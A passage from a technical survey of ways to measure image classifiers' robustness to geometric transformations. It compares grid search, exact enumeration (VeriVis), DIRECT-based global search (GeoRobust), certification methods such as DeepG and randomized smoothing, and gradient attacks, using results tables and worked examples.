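| Worst-of-10 pictures only | 89.75% → 89.29% | 70.35% → 68.28% | 38.21% → 36.04% |
| Worst-of-10 and unchanged pictures, with the penalty | 92.17% → 91.79% | 75.89% → 74.58% | 49.30% → 47.95% |

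Yang and colleagues considered these reductions minor and kept the coarser grid to save computation. That seems reasonable for comparing training methods, since the three methods rank in the same order on both grids. On CIFAR-10, the penalty's advantage over training on worst-of-10 pictures alone was larger on the finer grid, at 6.3 points compared with 5.5. But for the networks trained only on worst-of-10 pictures, the robust accuracy measured on the coarser grid was at least 2 points too high.

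The size of the drop probably depends on how scattered the failures are, because a narrow range of failing angles fits between grid points more easily than a wide one. The researchers mapped the failing angles for 100 CIFAR-10 images and found them more fragmented for the training method in the first row than for the other two. That method also lost the most accuracy on the finer grid, on all three datasets.

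If both grids are evenly spaced and include the ends of each range, the steps shrink from 2° to 0.81° and from 1.5 pixels to 0.67. The finer grid contains only 12 of the coarser grid's settings, those with an angle of −30°, 0° or 30° and each shift at −3 or 3 pixels. It also leaves out the unchanged picture, because it has an even number of values for each shift and so doesn't include a shift of zero.

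A picture that fails only at 8° with no shift would therefore count as a failure on the coarser grid but could pass at all 7,500 settings of the finer one. Requiring a correct answer on both grids could give a lower accuracy than either grid alone. For the networks trained only on worst-of-10 pictures, at least 2.07% of the pictures failed only on the finer grid. The share could be higher, because other pictures may have failed only on the coarser grid.

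Halving the steps avoids this problem. A grid of 61 × 9 × 9 settings contains all 775 original points, so accuracy on it can only stay the same or fall. It has 4,941 points, fewer than the 7,500 that Yang and colleagues used. If accuracy falls noticeably after one halving, the grid is probably too coarse. Even if it doesn't, narrower failures may remain between the points, and ruling them out requires a bound on how fast the loss can change.

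These comparisons also use only images 32 pixels wide. On ImageNet, five values between −24 and 24 pixels are 12 pixels apart. A 2° rotation moves a point at the middle of an edge by about half a pixel in a CIFAR-10 image, but by about 5 pixels in an ImageNet image. The ImageNet figure of 31.42% may therefore exceed robust accuracy by more than the CIFAR-10 figures do.

### A smaller grid that found more failures

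A grid with more points is not always a stronger test. The first version of the experiment, *A Rotation and a Translation Suffice* (2017), used seven values for each shift instead of five, or 1,519 settings in all. The standard CIFAR-10 network had a grid accuracy of 8.08% on that grid, compared with 2.80% on the later grid of 775 settings. It was probably the same network in both versions, since its accuracy on unchanged pictures was the same.

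Nearly all of the difference seems to come from the shifts. With rotations alone, accuracy was 24.83% in the first version and 24.71% in the later one. With shifts alone, it was 81.31% on 49 settings and 66.17% on 25.

A likely explanation is that seven evenly spaced values from −3 to 3 are all whole numbers, and whole-pixel shifts don't change the pixel values that stay in the frame. Five values include shifts of 1.5 pixels, which blur the picture slightly because the software has to blend neighbouring pixels. The standard network had seen random whole-pixel shifts in training, but not this blur. Networks trained on random rotations and shifts, including fractional shifts, scored almost the same on both grids, 80.09% and 79.01%.

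The MNIST result rose instead, from 0.01% to 26.02%, but accuracy on unmodified digits also changed, so the two results probably come from different networks.

If this explanation is right, the larger grid missed a class of failures because every shift in it was a special case. Randomly offsetting the grid, or adding some random draws to it, would guard against this.

### When enumeration is exact

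Even for a continuous parameter, enumeration can be exact if the software can produce only finitely many different pictures. Pei and colleagues built a tool called VeriVis on this idea. It applies to rotations that move each pixel to the nearest whole-number position without blending. Most small changes in the angle then leave the picture exactly as it was. A pixel at distance r from the centre, in direction α, jumps to a new position only when

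$$r\cos(\alpha+\varphi)\quad\text{or}\quad r\sin(\alpha+\varphi)$$

passes a value halfway between two whole numbers. VeriVis calculates these critical angles for every pixel, sorts them, and queries the network once for each distinct picture. If the answer never changes, the result is a proof for every angle in the range.

When a picture of 3 by 3 pixels is rotated by an angle φ, the centre pixel never moves. The four pixels at the middle of each edge are one unit from the centre and jump to a new position when sin φ reaches ½, at 30°. The four corner pixels are √2 units away and jump at about 24.3°. Rotations between 0° and 29° therefore produce only two different pictures, one below 24.3° and one above. A grid with angles of 0°, 10° and 20° would query the first picture three times and miss the second, while two angles, one on each side of 24.3°, would cover the whole range.

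The numbers are much larger for real pictures. Rotating a 224-by-224-pixel picture by up to 2° either way can produce as many as 95,496 different pictures, while a grid with 2° steps has only three angles in that range. Changing the brightness by up to 100 levels either way produces about 200. VGG-19, a large image network of the time, took about 12 minutes per picture for the rotations and 5 seconds for brightness on a laptop with a graphics processor. If the count grows in proportion to the range, rotations of up to 30° would take about three hours per picture.

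In tests on ten pictures per network, the predictions of the four ImageNet networks with 224-pixel inputs changed on an average of 8,783 to 25,308 rotated versions of each picture, or about 9% to 27% of the possible maximum. All these failures occurred within 2° of upright. But ten pictures is a small sample, and moving pixels without blending leaves jagged edges that may cause some of the errors.

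For transformations with few possible results, Pei and colleagues could test MobileNet, a small image network, on all 100,000 ImageNet test pictures. Its answer stayed the same for 28.5% of the pictures under every allowed amount of median smoothing, and for 32.8% under every reflection. These figures are not directly comparable with its ordinary accuracy of 70.7%, because a picture passes the VeriVis test if the answer never changes, even if that answer is wrong.

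The main limitation is that pixels must not blend. *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) describes bilinear interpolation, which blends them, as the most common choice, and Engstrom and colleagues also use it. With blending, pixel values change gradually with the angle, so almost every angle gives a slightly different picture and there are far too many to list. A proof for images rotated without blending does not carry over to images rotated with it.

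### What two more parameters cost

VeriVis tests combined transformations by trying every combination of their values. With 9 amounts of smoothing, 200 brightness changes and 400 shifts, that makes 720,000 images per original. Pei and colleagues found more failures under combinations than they would get by multiplying the counts for the separate transformations, so testing each transformation separately isn't a safe way to save queries.

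Ordinary grids grow in the same way. Adding contrast and brightness to the 775 settings, with ten values each, gives

$$31\times5\times5\times10\times10=77{,}500$$

queries per picture. For the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, the total rises from 7.75 million to 775 million. A tester who keeps to 775 queries can afford only three values for each of the five parameters, because four would already need 1,024. The angles would then be −30°, 0° and 30°.

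Such a coarse grid no longer approximates the ground truth well. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) compared grid search with a gradient attack on several transformations applied one after another. The gradient attack, with five starting points and ten steps from each, fooled the network more often and took much less computation. The paper attributes this to the grid's fixed values and notes that finding more failures would require a denser grid. Grid search had the advantage in the experiments with rotations and shifts because there were only three parameters, so the available queries allowed small steps in each.

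Training requires finding a worst case for every picture each time it is used, so the amount of computation matters even more than in testing. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) uses grid search only to test finished models, because grid search takes too many queries even with few parameters. For each picture, the search selects a setting that causes a wrong answer if there is one, and uses the loss only to break ties. This avoids selecting the setting with the highest loss when it gives a correct answer but another setting gives a wrong one.

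When each query is a simulation run, a full grid takes too long even for testing. At one minute per run, 77,500 runs would take about 54 days for a single starting scene.

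## Global optimization and certificates that bound the worst case

A grid uses as many queries where the loss is low as where it is high. Global optimization begins with a few widely spaced queries and adds more where the highest loss could still be. Like any attack, it can find failures, but proving that none exist requires a certificate.

### DIRECT, worked by hand

Jones, Perttunen and Stuckman published DIRECT in 1993. It works as follows:

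1. Rescale the parameters so that Δ becomes a cube with sides of length 1, and query its centre.
2. Cut the cube into thirds and query the centre of each new box.
3. Select every box that could contain the highest loss under some Lipschitz constant.
4. Cut the selected boxes into thirds, query the new centres, and return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

The middle third keeps the old centre, so each cut needs only two new queries.

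With a known Lipschitz constant K, the loss in a box with centre c and half-width σ could reach at most g(c) + Kσ. DIRECT has no value for K, so it considers all positive values. It selects box p if at least one K satisfies both of these conditions:

$$g(c_p)+K\sigma_p\;\ge\;g(c_q)+K\sigma_q\ \text{ for every box } q,\qquad g(c_p)+K\sigma_p\;\ge\;g_{\text{best}}+\tau\,|g_{\text{best}}|$$

Here g_best is the highest loss so far, and τ is a small tolerance that keeps the search from pursuing tiny improvements. As K grows, the preference shifts from boxes with a high loss at the centre to big boxes. DIRECT therefore always cuts the best of the largest boxes, however low its loss, and usually also a smaller box near the current best.

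Take the dog picture again, with rotation only. Suppose its loss is 0.1 at most angles. One peak reaches 3.1 at −23° and falls by 0.5 per degree on either side. The other reaches 0.6 at 8° and falls by 0.05 per degree. In degrees, without the rescaling, the first three rounds are:

| Round | Range cut into thirds | New queries and their loss | Highest loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0°: 0.20 | 0.20 |
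| 1 | −30° to 30° | −20°: 1.60; 20°: 0.10 | 1.60 |
| 2 | −30° to −10° | −26.7°: 1.27; −13.3°: 0.10 | 1.60 |
| 3 | −23.3° to −16.7° | −22.2°: 2.71; −17.8°: 0.49 | 2.71 |
| 3 | −10° to 10° | −6.7°: 0.10; 6.7°: 0.53 | 2.71 |

Round 3 cuts two boxes because round 2 leaves boxes of two sizes. The loss could reach 1.6 + 3.33K in the small box around −20° and 0.2 + 10K in the large box around 0°. The small box has the higher limit if K is below 0.21 per degree, and the large box does if K is above that.

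After nine queries, DIRECT is within 0.8° of the peak. A grid of nine angles would have done slightly better, with a loss of 2.85 at −22.5°. Four more queries in the next round bring DIRECT to a loss of 3.08, while the best point on a grid of 13 angles has a loss of only 2.10.

With several parameters, DIRECT cuts only the longest sides of a box. It cuts first along the parameter that gave the best new result, so the most promising points end up in the larger boxes.

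### GeoRobust

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, adapted DIRECT to rotation, shifts and scaling in a tool called GeoRobust. It searches for the lowest margin, which is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label:

$$m(\delta)=f_y(T(x;\delta))-\max_{k\neq y} f_k(T(x;\delta))$$

A negative margin means a wrong answer.

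DIRECT uses few queries, but a graphics processor can classify a batch of pictures almost as fast as one. GeoRobust therefore cuts more than one box of each size per round (up to two in the main experiments) and queries all the new centres together. It also caps the number of cuts along each parameter at a depth D, usually five or six, so that it can't keep refining one spot.

At any point, GeoRobust can also estimate how low the true margin might be. It multiplies the steepest slope between any two points it has compared by half the summed side lengths of the current best box, then subtracts the product from the lowest margin found. If the result is above zero, GeoRobust counts the image as verified.

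In tests with one parameter on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this estimate gave the same share of robust pictures as a grid search with 2,000 queries, in all five settings. GeoRobust averaged 244 queries. On ImageNet, the researchers used a ResNet50, a common image network, which classified 74% of the unchanged pictures correctly. They allowed rotations of up to 20°, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scaling by up to 10%:

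| Transformations | GeoRobust | Random sampling | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 58%, 667 queries | 58%, 2,000 queries | 58%, 2,000 queries |
| Rotation and shifts | 46%, 1,187 queries | 51%, 6,000 queries | 49%, 10,000 queries |
| Rotation, shifts and scaling | 46%, 1,295 queries | 49%, 8,000 queries | 46%, 100,000 queries |

With all the transformations together, GeoRobust took 4.5 seconds per picture and the grid took 251. The percentages are not quite comparable, because GeoRobust's is the share of pictures whose estimated lowest margin is positive, while the other two are the shares for which the search found no mistake. A cautious estimate lowers GeoRobust's percentage even when its search finds no extra failures, so 46% against 49% does not prove that GeoRobust found more failures.

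Wang and colleagues report both kinds of figure for 18 ImageNet classifiers under the same three transformations. GeoRobust needed between 805 and 1,661 queries per picture on average, and between 3 and 11 seconds, even for a network with 300 million weights. These are six of the 18:

| Classifier | Unchanged pictures | No mistake found | Verified by the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 64.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
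| ResNet50 | 78.4% | 54.0% | 31.1% |
| Wide ResNet50 | 81.6% | 49.4% | 40.0% |
| ResNet101 | 80.0% | 54.2% | 48.2% |
| Swin | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% |
| Large BEiT | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% |

The gap between the last two columns ranges from 1.6 to 22.9 points across the 18 networks, which is wide enough to affect the study's conclusions. The researchers conclude that making a network deeper helps more than making it wider. The verified column supports this, with ResNet101 far ahead of ResNet50. But the search found mistakes on almost the same share of pictures for both, and ResNet152, which is deeper still, did no better at 53.8%.

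An adversarially trained Inception v3 did little better than the ordinary version, at 30.6% compared with 28.2% in the column for mistakes found.

Even this search is slow for training. GeoRobust took about 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with a single parameter, so one pass over the 50,000 training images would take about ten hours.

### What the convergence guarantee covers

DIRECT eventually cuts every box, so its queries come arbitrarily close to every point in Δ. If the loss is continuous, the highest loss found therefore approaches the true maximum. Wang and colleagues also prove a rate. With n parameters and K measured on the unit cube, the optimality gap after T rounds is less than

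$$K\,(T+1)^{-1/n}$$

In the dog example, a rate of 0.5 per degree over a 60° range gives K = 30. Guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 then takes about 300 rounds of at least two queries each. A grid of 150 angles, 0.4° apart, gives the same guarantee. With three parameters and the same K, the formula gives 27 million rounds.

At full depth, GeoRobust can make up to 3^(nD) queries, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge is equivalent to a grid search. With four parameters (rotation, two shifts and scaling) and a depth of six, that is about 282 billion queries. The ImageNet runs stopped after an average of 1,295. Their good results are evidence that these losses are fairly easy to search, and the theorem explains almost none of that success.

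The estimated bound on the margin is not a certificate either. It holds only if the best box contains the true worst case and the steepest measured slope is steep enough. Suppose the dog's peak at −23° extends only 2° to either side. The query at −20° then returns 0.1, so DIRECT turns to the middle of the range and finds the peak at 8°. Until a query lands on the narrow peak, the steepest slope measured is about 0.05 per degree, and the same kind of estimate puts the worst loss near 0.6 or 0.7, although the true worst loss is 3.1.

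### The runway system

In August 2026, Theau and Ducoffe of Airbus tested GeoRobust on their camera-based aircraft landing system, which uses a YOLOv8-Pose network to mark the four corners of the runway. They used 100 random pictures and set limits on camera roll from ±2°, typical of light turbulence, to ±30°, which airliners seldom exceed. In some tests they also multiplied the contrast by a factor, which ranged from 0.9 to 1.1 at the narrowest and from 0.4 to 2.5 at the widest. Their main measure was the survival rate, the share of pictures whose position error stayed within 1,000 metres at the worst setting found.

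With roll alone, the gradient attack did no better than random search, and GeoRobust produced the lowest survival rate at every limit. With contrast added, the gradient attack did worse than random search. GeoRobust reduced the survival rate to near zero at the widest limits.

The researchers also fixed the limits at ±10° of roll and a contrast factor of 0.7 to 1.4, and varied the time allowed per picture. The gradient attack's median error levelled off at around 500 metres, while GeoRobust's passed 1,000 metres within two seconds.

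GeoRobust needed about 15° of roll to make 90% of the pictures fail within 2,600 metres of the runway, and about 30° farther away. At most distances, the gradient attack reached the study's limit of 45° without making 90% fail. An unsuccessful attack does not guarantee robustness, and GeoRobust had already found failures at much smaller angles, although Theau and Ducoffe describe the 45° limit as the edge of a zone of guaranteed robustness.

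The use of a differentiable substitute for the geometric solver may have further weakened the gradient attack. The researchers checked the substitute on 1,000 pictures and found similar median errors, 238 metres for the substitute and 201 for the original. They concluded that the shape of the loss caused the attack's failure. However, a few very bad results raised the substitute's mean relative error to 58.6%, and an attack searches for very bad results. The researchers also set the error to 5,000 metres when the detector missed the runway altogether, which creates a jump with no gradient to follow.

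The study shows which solver found the most failures, but not how many failures every solver missed. For roll alone, a grid with steps of 0.1° would need only 601 queries per image and would have given a good idea of that number.

To apply the convergence guarantee, Theau and Ducoffe assume that the same detection stays the most confident throughout Δ, and that the marked corners move at a limited rate and never form a layout the solver can't handle. They leave out shifts of the picture because those could change which detection is selected. But a large roll or a change of contrast might do so too, and the penalty of 5,000 metres is itself a jump. Any such jump voids the guarantee. The failures that GeoRobust found are still real, since each comes from an actual run of the tested software. But the assumption excludes a switch to a wrong detection, which could be among the most dangerous failures.

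### Why a smaller search area is not a safe area

With roll limited to ±15°, the remaining search area shrank by more than 80% in ten rounds. Theau and Ducoffe measure this area as the total volume of the boxes that GeoRobust currently selects for cutting, as a share of Δ. They write that the search discards "mathematically safe regions", but a box that isn't selected in one round can be selected in the next.

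In the dog example, this measure starts at 100% and falls to 33% after the first round, when DIRECT selects only the left third of the range. After the second round it rises to 44%, because the selection includes the middle third again. With the narrower peak at −23°, DIRECT selects only the middle third after the first round, so the worst angle lies in the part it has supposedly discarded. So the study's claim that the selected boxes necessarily contain the worst case is wrong. GeoRobust's extra boxes make such a miss less likely but can't rule it out.

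With a known Lipschitz constant K, a search can discard boxes without missing the worst case. If K is 0.5 per degree, the nine queries in the first example rule out any loss above 2.71, the highest already found, on about 31° of the 60° range. The model can still fail in a discarded area. Those 31° include −20°, where the loss is 1.6 and the model gives "dog" a probability of only 0.20.

Theau and Ducoffe suggest running a slower, exact verifier on the remaining area. That may help locate the failures precisely, but certifying the system would also require a proof for the other 80%.

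### Certificates that bound every pixel

A useful Lipschitz constant for a whole network is hard to prove. Balunović and colleagues avoided the problem in 2019 with DeepG, which applies Lipschitz bounds only to the image transformation, whose formula is known exactly. *Certified geometric robustness* explains the procedure. For each pixel and a short interval of angles, DeepG:

1. calculates the pixel's value at a sample of angles and fits one straight line below all these values and another above them;
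2. computes a Lipschitz constant for the distance between the pixel's value and each line;
3. works out how far the value could cross a line between samples, and moves the line by at least that much.

Suppose a pixel has the values 0.20, 0.50 and 0.40 at angles of 0°, 1° and 2°. The line 0.20 + 0.10φ, where φ is the angle in degrees, lies on or below all three values. No angle in this range is more than half a degree from a sample, so if the gap between the pixel value and the line changes by at most 0.4 per degree, the value can drop at most 0.2 below the line. Lowering the line by 0.2, to 0.10φ, therefore makes it a valid lower bound at every angle from 0° to 2°. With samples every 0.1°, a shift of 0.02 would be enough.

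A verifier then carries the lines for all the pixels through the network, layer by layer. This gives a lower bound on the correct label's score and an upper bound on every other score. If the lower bound is higher than every upper bound, the picture has a certificate for that interval.

The lines also enclose pictures that no rotation can produce, and the verifier adds slack at each layer, so a proof can fail even when the network is robust on that picture. Shorter intervals reduce the slack but require more proofs.

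*Certified geometric robustness* also presents a faster version, Super-DeepG, which replaces the slow optimization steps with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. The researchers reran DeepG for comparison on an ordinary processor with 20 cores, using the first 100 test pictures of each dataset:

| Rotation range and interval | Unchanged pictures correct | Certified | DeepG, per picture | Super-DeepG, per picture |
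|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±30°, in steps of 6° | 98% | 86% | 48 s | 0.13 s |
| MNIST, ±30°, in steps of 1° | 98% | 98% | 211 s | 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10, ±10°, in steps of 1° | 74% | 65% | 2,390 s | 1.90 s |
| TinyImageNet, ±5°, in steps of 0.02° | 59% | 18% | not run | 3.73 s |

The networks are small. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks have four and five layers and, judging by the layer sizes, about 0.7 million weights each, compared with 26 million for a ResNet50. The TinyImageNet network has seven layers.

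These figures also depend on how the network was trained. FGV, an even faster verifier, certified 63% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10° on a network trained to suit it. It certified at most 23% on the network in the table, which had no such training.

Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, tightened the bounds by using two connected lines on each side of the pixel's value instead of one. In a test on 50 MNIST digits, with rotations of up to 10° and no splitting into intervals, this raised the share of digits certified for a small convolutional network from 20% to 48%.

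In their comparison with DeepG's published results, much of the gain came from a more exact verifier. For MNIST rotations of up to 30°, the certified share rose from 87.8% to 90.8% with the new verifier and single lines, and to 92.9% with two lines. For combined rotation and shearing on CIFAR-10, it rose from 54.2% to 65.0% with single lines and 66.0% with two. Super-DeepG later beat the MNIST result using single lines and shorter intervals.

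In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) extended the two-line method to a camera that moves in three dimensions in front of a flat scene, such as a road sign or a runway. On MNIST, they certified 76% of pictures when the camera turned sideways by up to 1°, 25% for up to 5° and none for up to 10°. On CIFAR-10, computing the bounds took about half an hour per picture.

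They certified no pictures for a set of traffic-sign networks, where many of the proofs timed out. For a classifier that detects whether a runway is visible, they certified 16% of pictures when the camera moved by up to 10 centimetres and 1% when it turned by up to 1°.

A missing certificate doesn't prove that a network is fragile, though some of these networks may well be. Durand and colleagues take these figures as signs of real vulnerability, but they computed one set of bounds for the whole range, and they note that the usual remedy for large movements is to split it. On MNIST, splitting the range raised Super-DeepG's certified share from 86% to 98% without any change to the network.

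### Certificates by random voting

Randomized smoothing scales to larger networks because it only needs their answers. It replaces the network with a vote. The smoothed classifier rotates the picture by many random angles, drawn from a normal distribution around zero, runs the network on each version, and returns the most common answer. If an attacker has already turned the picture by a few degrees, the distribution moves by the same amount but still overlaps heavily with the old one, so the vote can change only so much. With a standard deviation s and a share of at least p for the winning label, the answer stays the same for every rotation smaller than

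$$s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For s = 10° and p = 90%, the limit is 12.8°.

This formula assumes that rotating an image by 5° and then by 10° gives the same picture as rotating it once by 15°. This is only approximately true because rotation blends pixels, so a certificate for rotation must also allow for the difference. Fischer, Baader and Vechev developed smoothing for image transformations in 2020, and Li, Weber and colleagues introduced TSS (transformation-specific smoothing) in 2021.

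Wang and colleagues quote certified rates for CIFAR-10 from earlier papers, which used different networks. For rotations up to 10°, TSS certified 70.6% of pictures, DeepG 62.5% and the method of Fischer and co-authors 37%. For rotations up to 30°, TSS certified 63.6%, DeepG 10.6% and Fischer's method 22%. TSS took about 18 seconds per MNIST picture and 20 minutes per ImageNet picture.

The certificate applies only to the vote, so each prediction after deployment requires many runs of the network. The share p also comes from a finite sample, so the certificate has a small probability of being wrong. Wang and colleagues add that these methods handle only one transformation at a time.

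### Bracketing robust accuracy

On the same model, pictures and perturbation set, an attack and a certificate limit robust accuracy from opposite sides:

$$\text{certified share}\;\le\;\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}$$

Pictures between the two limits have neither a proof nor a known failure. Accuracy on unchanged pictures is also an upper limit on robust accuracy, since the attacker can choose to change nothing. For the MNIST network in the table above, the certified share and the accuracy on unchanged pictures are both 98%, so robust accuracy on those 100 digits is exactly 98% for rotations of up to 30°. Robust accuracy is between 65% and 74% for the CIFAR-10 network, and between 18% and 59% for TinyImageNet. An attack could lower the upper limit for both.

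For the larger TSS network on CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10°, certified accuracy is 70.6% and accuracy under the TSS team's own attack is 76.4%. A grid search by Wang and colleagues left 74.8% of images correctly classified. That result would narrow the gap between certified and attacked accuracy to 4.2 points if the search tested the smoothed classifier and not just the network inside it.

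The upper limit is valid only if each failure comes from a real δ. Batten and colleagues tested a two-layer MNIST network on rotations of up to 5°. With one line on each side, their verifier proved 26% of the digits robust and found counterexamples for the other 74%. With two lines on each side, the figures were 28% and 72%. If both runs used the same 50 digits, one digit has a counterexample from the first run and a proof of robustness from the second. For shearing there are three such digits. The likely reason is that the verifier searched everything between the lines, including pictures that no transformation produces. A tester should therefore run the network on the actual transformed picture before counting a failure.

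Extra computation should go to pictures that are neither certified nor successfully attacked, through shorter intervals for the verifier or a longer search by the attack. The result also depends on which pictures are tested. If 65 out of 100 have a certificate, the certified share for the whole dataset could easily be 9 percentage points higher or lower.

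## Tests of gradient ascent through differentiable image transforms

To use gradient ascent on a rotation, an attacker needs the slope of the loss with respect to the angle, so both the model and the image transformation have to be differentiable. Ascent reaches the top of a peak in far fewer queries than a grid search when the slope is a good guide, but for rotations and shifts the slope often isn't a good guide.

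### From the loss to the angle

To draw a rotated picture, the software goes through the pixels of the new picture and looks up where each one came from in the original. For a new pixel p at (a′, b′), undoing the shift and the rotation gives the lookup point

$$a_p=(a'-u)\cos\varphi+(b'-v)\sin\varphi,\qquad b_p=-(a'-u)\sin\varphi+(b'-v)\cos\varphi$$

A small increase in φ moves this point along a circle around the centre. With φ in radians, the derivative of a_p with respect to φ is b_p, and the derivative of b_p is −a_p.

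The lookup point usually lies between pixels, so the software blends the four pixels around it. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, write the blended value as

$$x'_p=\sum_{q} x_q\,(1-|a_p-a_q|)\,(1-|b_p-b_q|)$$

where q runs over those four pixels. The horizontal slope of this value is the difference between the right-hand and left-hand pixels, averaged over the two rows. The vertical slope is the difference between the rows, averaged over the two columns. The chain rule joins the pieces:

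$$\frac{dL}{d\varphi}=\sum_p \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_p}\left(b_p\,\frac{\partial x'_p}{\partial a_p}-a_p\,\frac{\partial x'_p}{\partial b_p}\right)$$

The first factor is the response of the loss to pixel p, and one backward pass through the model supplies it for every pixel.

Suppose b_p is 12, the pixels to the right of the lookup point are 0.4 brighter than those to the left, and the two rows are alike. The new pixel then brightens by 12 × 0.4 = 4.8 per radian, or 0.084 per degree. If the loss rises by 0.5 per unit of brightness, this pixel adds 0.042 per degree to the slope of the loss.

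The slope calculation uses only the four pixels around each lookup point, but a rotation can move a point well beyond them. A 30° turn moves the corner of a 32-pixel picture by nearly 12 pixels. Even a 2.5° turn moves it by about one pixel, so the slope there soon depends on different pixels. This makes little difference in a patch of clear sky, but in fur or grass the slope may reverse. For the dog picture, the slope at 5° therefore gives hardly any information about the peak at −23°.

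The blending formula also has a kink wherever a lookup point crosses a row or column of pixels. In the unchanged picture, every lookup point sits exactly on a pixel, so the slope to the left may differ from the slope to the right, and the software uses one of them. Starting from a random setting avoids this problem.

### Steps, limits and missing gradients

An angle and a shift have different units, which affects the size of each step. If the attacker adds a fixed multiple of the raw gradient, measuring the angle in radians instead of degrees makes each turn about 3,300 times as large, because the unit enters once through the slope and again through the step. Engstrom and colleagues set the step size to 1% of each parameter's range, which is 0.6° for the angle and 0.06 pixels for shifts of small pictures. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* uses only the sign of the slope:

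$$\delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\partial L/\partial\delta)\big)$$

Every step then has the same length α, however steep the loss is. Clipping the angle to the allowed range is the projection in projected gradient descent. If the loss is still rising at the 30° limit, the search stays there.

Some transformations have no usable gradient. In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) encountered this problem with the hue, saturation and value description of colour, whose derivative changes abruptly between colours. They replaced its usual cone with a hexagonal pyramid and used that version in the attack. Their attack lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network from 92.3% to 2.1%.

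In that case the substitute changed only how the attack represented colours, and the network still received real recoloured pictures. Substituting for part of the tested system, as Theau and Ducoffe did for the geometric solver in their aircraft landing system, is riskier because the attack may maximize a loss that differs from the real system's.

### 200 gradient steps against ten random draws

Engstrom and colleagues started each gradient attack at a random setting and took 200 steps. They compared this attack with worst-of-10 and with the grid of 775 settings, on networks from 2019 or earlier. The table shows the share of pictures classified correctly, and its second column shows that share when each picture gets a single random setting.

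| Network | Unchanged | One random setting | Gradient, 200 steps | Worst-of-10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training | 99.31% | 94.23% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, trained against pixel noise | 98.65% | 88.02% | 81.23% | 51.18% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 92.62% | 60.93% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against pixel noise | 80.21% | 58.33% | 33.24% | 19.38% | 6.02% |
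| CIFAR-10, random rotations and shifts | 90.02% | 90.92% | 85.92% | 79.92% | 58.92% |
| ImageNet, standard training | 75.96% | 63.39% | 63.12% | 47.83% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet, random rotations and shifts | 65.96% | 68.60% | 66.05% | 50.62% | 32.90% |

The gradient attack was the weakest of the three searches on every network. If a backward pass takes about as long as a forward pass, its 200 steps take as much computation as 400 forward passes, which is 40 times as much as worst-of-10 and half as much as the grid.

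On the standard CIFAR-10 network, a tester who relied on the gradient attack would report robust accuracy of about 63%, when the true figure is below 3%. In the last row, the attacked accuracy of 66.05% is slightly above the accuracy on unchanged pictures. The tester would conclude that rotations and shifts do no harm, when they can fool this network on half of the pictures it normally gets right.

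Gradient ascent achieved very little on the standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, where accuracy after 200 steps was about the same as at one random setting. On CIFAR-10 it was slightly higher, which can happen if fixed-size steps jump over a narrow peak and the attack keeps its last setting instead of its best.

The CIFAR-10 network trained against pixel noise is the exception, because gradient ascent lowered its accuracy 25 points more than one random setting did. Training against pixel noise limits how fast the loss changes under small pixel changes, so it probably also smooths the loss as a function of the angle. If so, gradient ascent is difficult partly because of the network, not only because of the rotation. Because gradient ascent works better on some networks than others, it can rank them wrongly. The standard CIFAR-10 network looks nearly twice as robust under gradient ascent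 as the one trained against pixel noise, but it does worse under grid search.

Yang and colleagues also found in 2019 that grid search exposed more failures than gradient ascent on the same three parameters, using other networks.

### Why the ascent stops

Engstrom and colleagues attribute the attack's weak results to the shape of the loss, which has low peaks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and flat regions on MNIST. But the attack also used only one start per picture and a fixed step size, and any of these could stop a search too early.

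The dog picture shows how much the number of starts can matter. In the version used to illustrate DIRECT, the loss has a high peak of 3.1 at −23°, extending 6° to either side, and a low peak of 0.6 at 8°, extending 10° to either side. It is flat everywhere else. A random start therefore has a 20% chance of landing on the high peak and a 33% chance of landing on the low one. In the remaining 47% of cases, the slope is zero and the search stays where it started.

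Now suppose the model fails wherever it gives "dog" a probability below one half. These failures cover about 9.6° around the high peak, or 16% of the range. Ten random draws find a failure 83% of the time, compared with 20% for one ascent of 200 steps. Raising the chance for ascent to 95% would take 14 separate ascents, or 2,800 steps. A grid with 1° spacing would be certain to find a failure in 61 queries.

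Part of the gap between the gradient attack and worst-of-10 exists because the gradient attack had one starting point and worst-of-10 had ten. Gradient ascent from each of the ten random settings would be at least as strong as worst-of-10, provided it kept the best setting it visited. The experiment does show that trying nine more random settings strengthened the attack far more than taking 200 gradient steps from the first.

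Step size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Theau and Ducoffe used Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and applied it directly to the error in the aircraft's position. It still did no better than random search on camera roll. But their loss is very different from a classifier's, so this is only indirect evidence about the CIFAR-10 result.

The loss plots published by Engstrom and colleagues show both local peaks and flat regions, but not how many of the failed searches ended in each. A tester could find out by computing the loss at a few settings around the point where each search stopped. The search stopped on a peak if the loss is lower on all sides, and in a flat region if the loss is the same. A search that keeps jumping between two settings has too large a step. Restarts help with peaks, wider sampling with flat regions, and smaller steps with jumping.

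### Displacement fields

Gradients work very well on some transformations that look similar to rotation. Xiao and colleagues gave every pixel its own small displacement, so a picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 2,048 parameters. Their method, stAdv, minimizes

$$L_{\text{adv}}+\tau\sum_{p}\sum_{q\in N(p)}\lVert f_p-f_q\rVert$$

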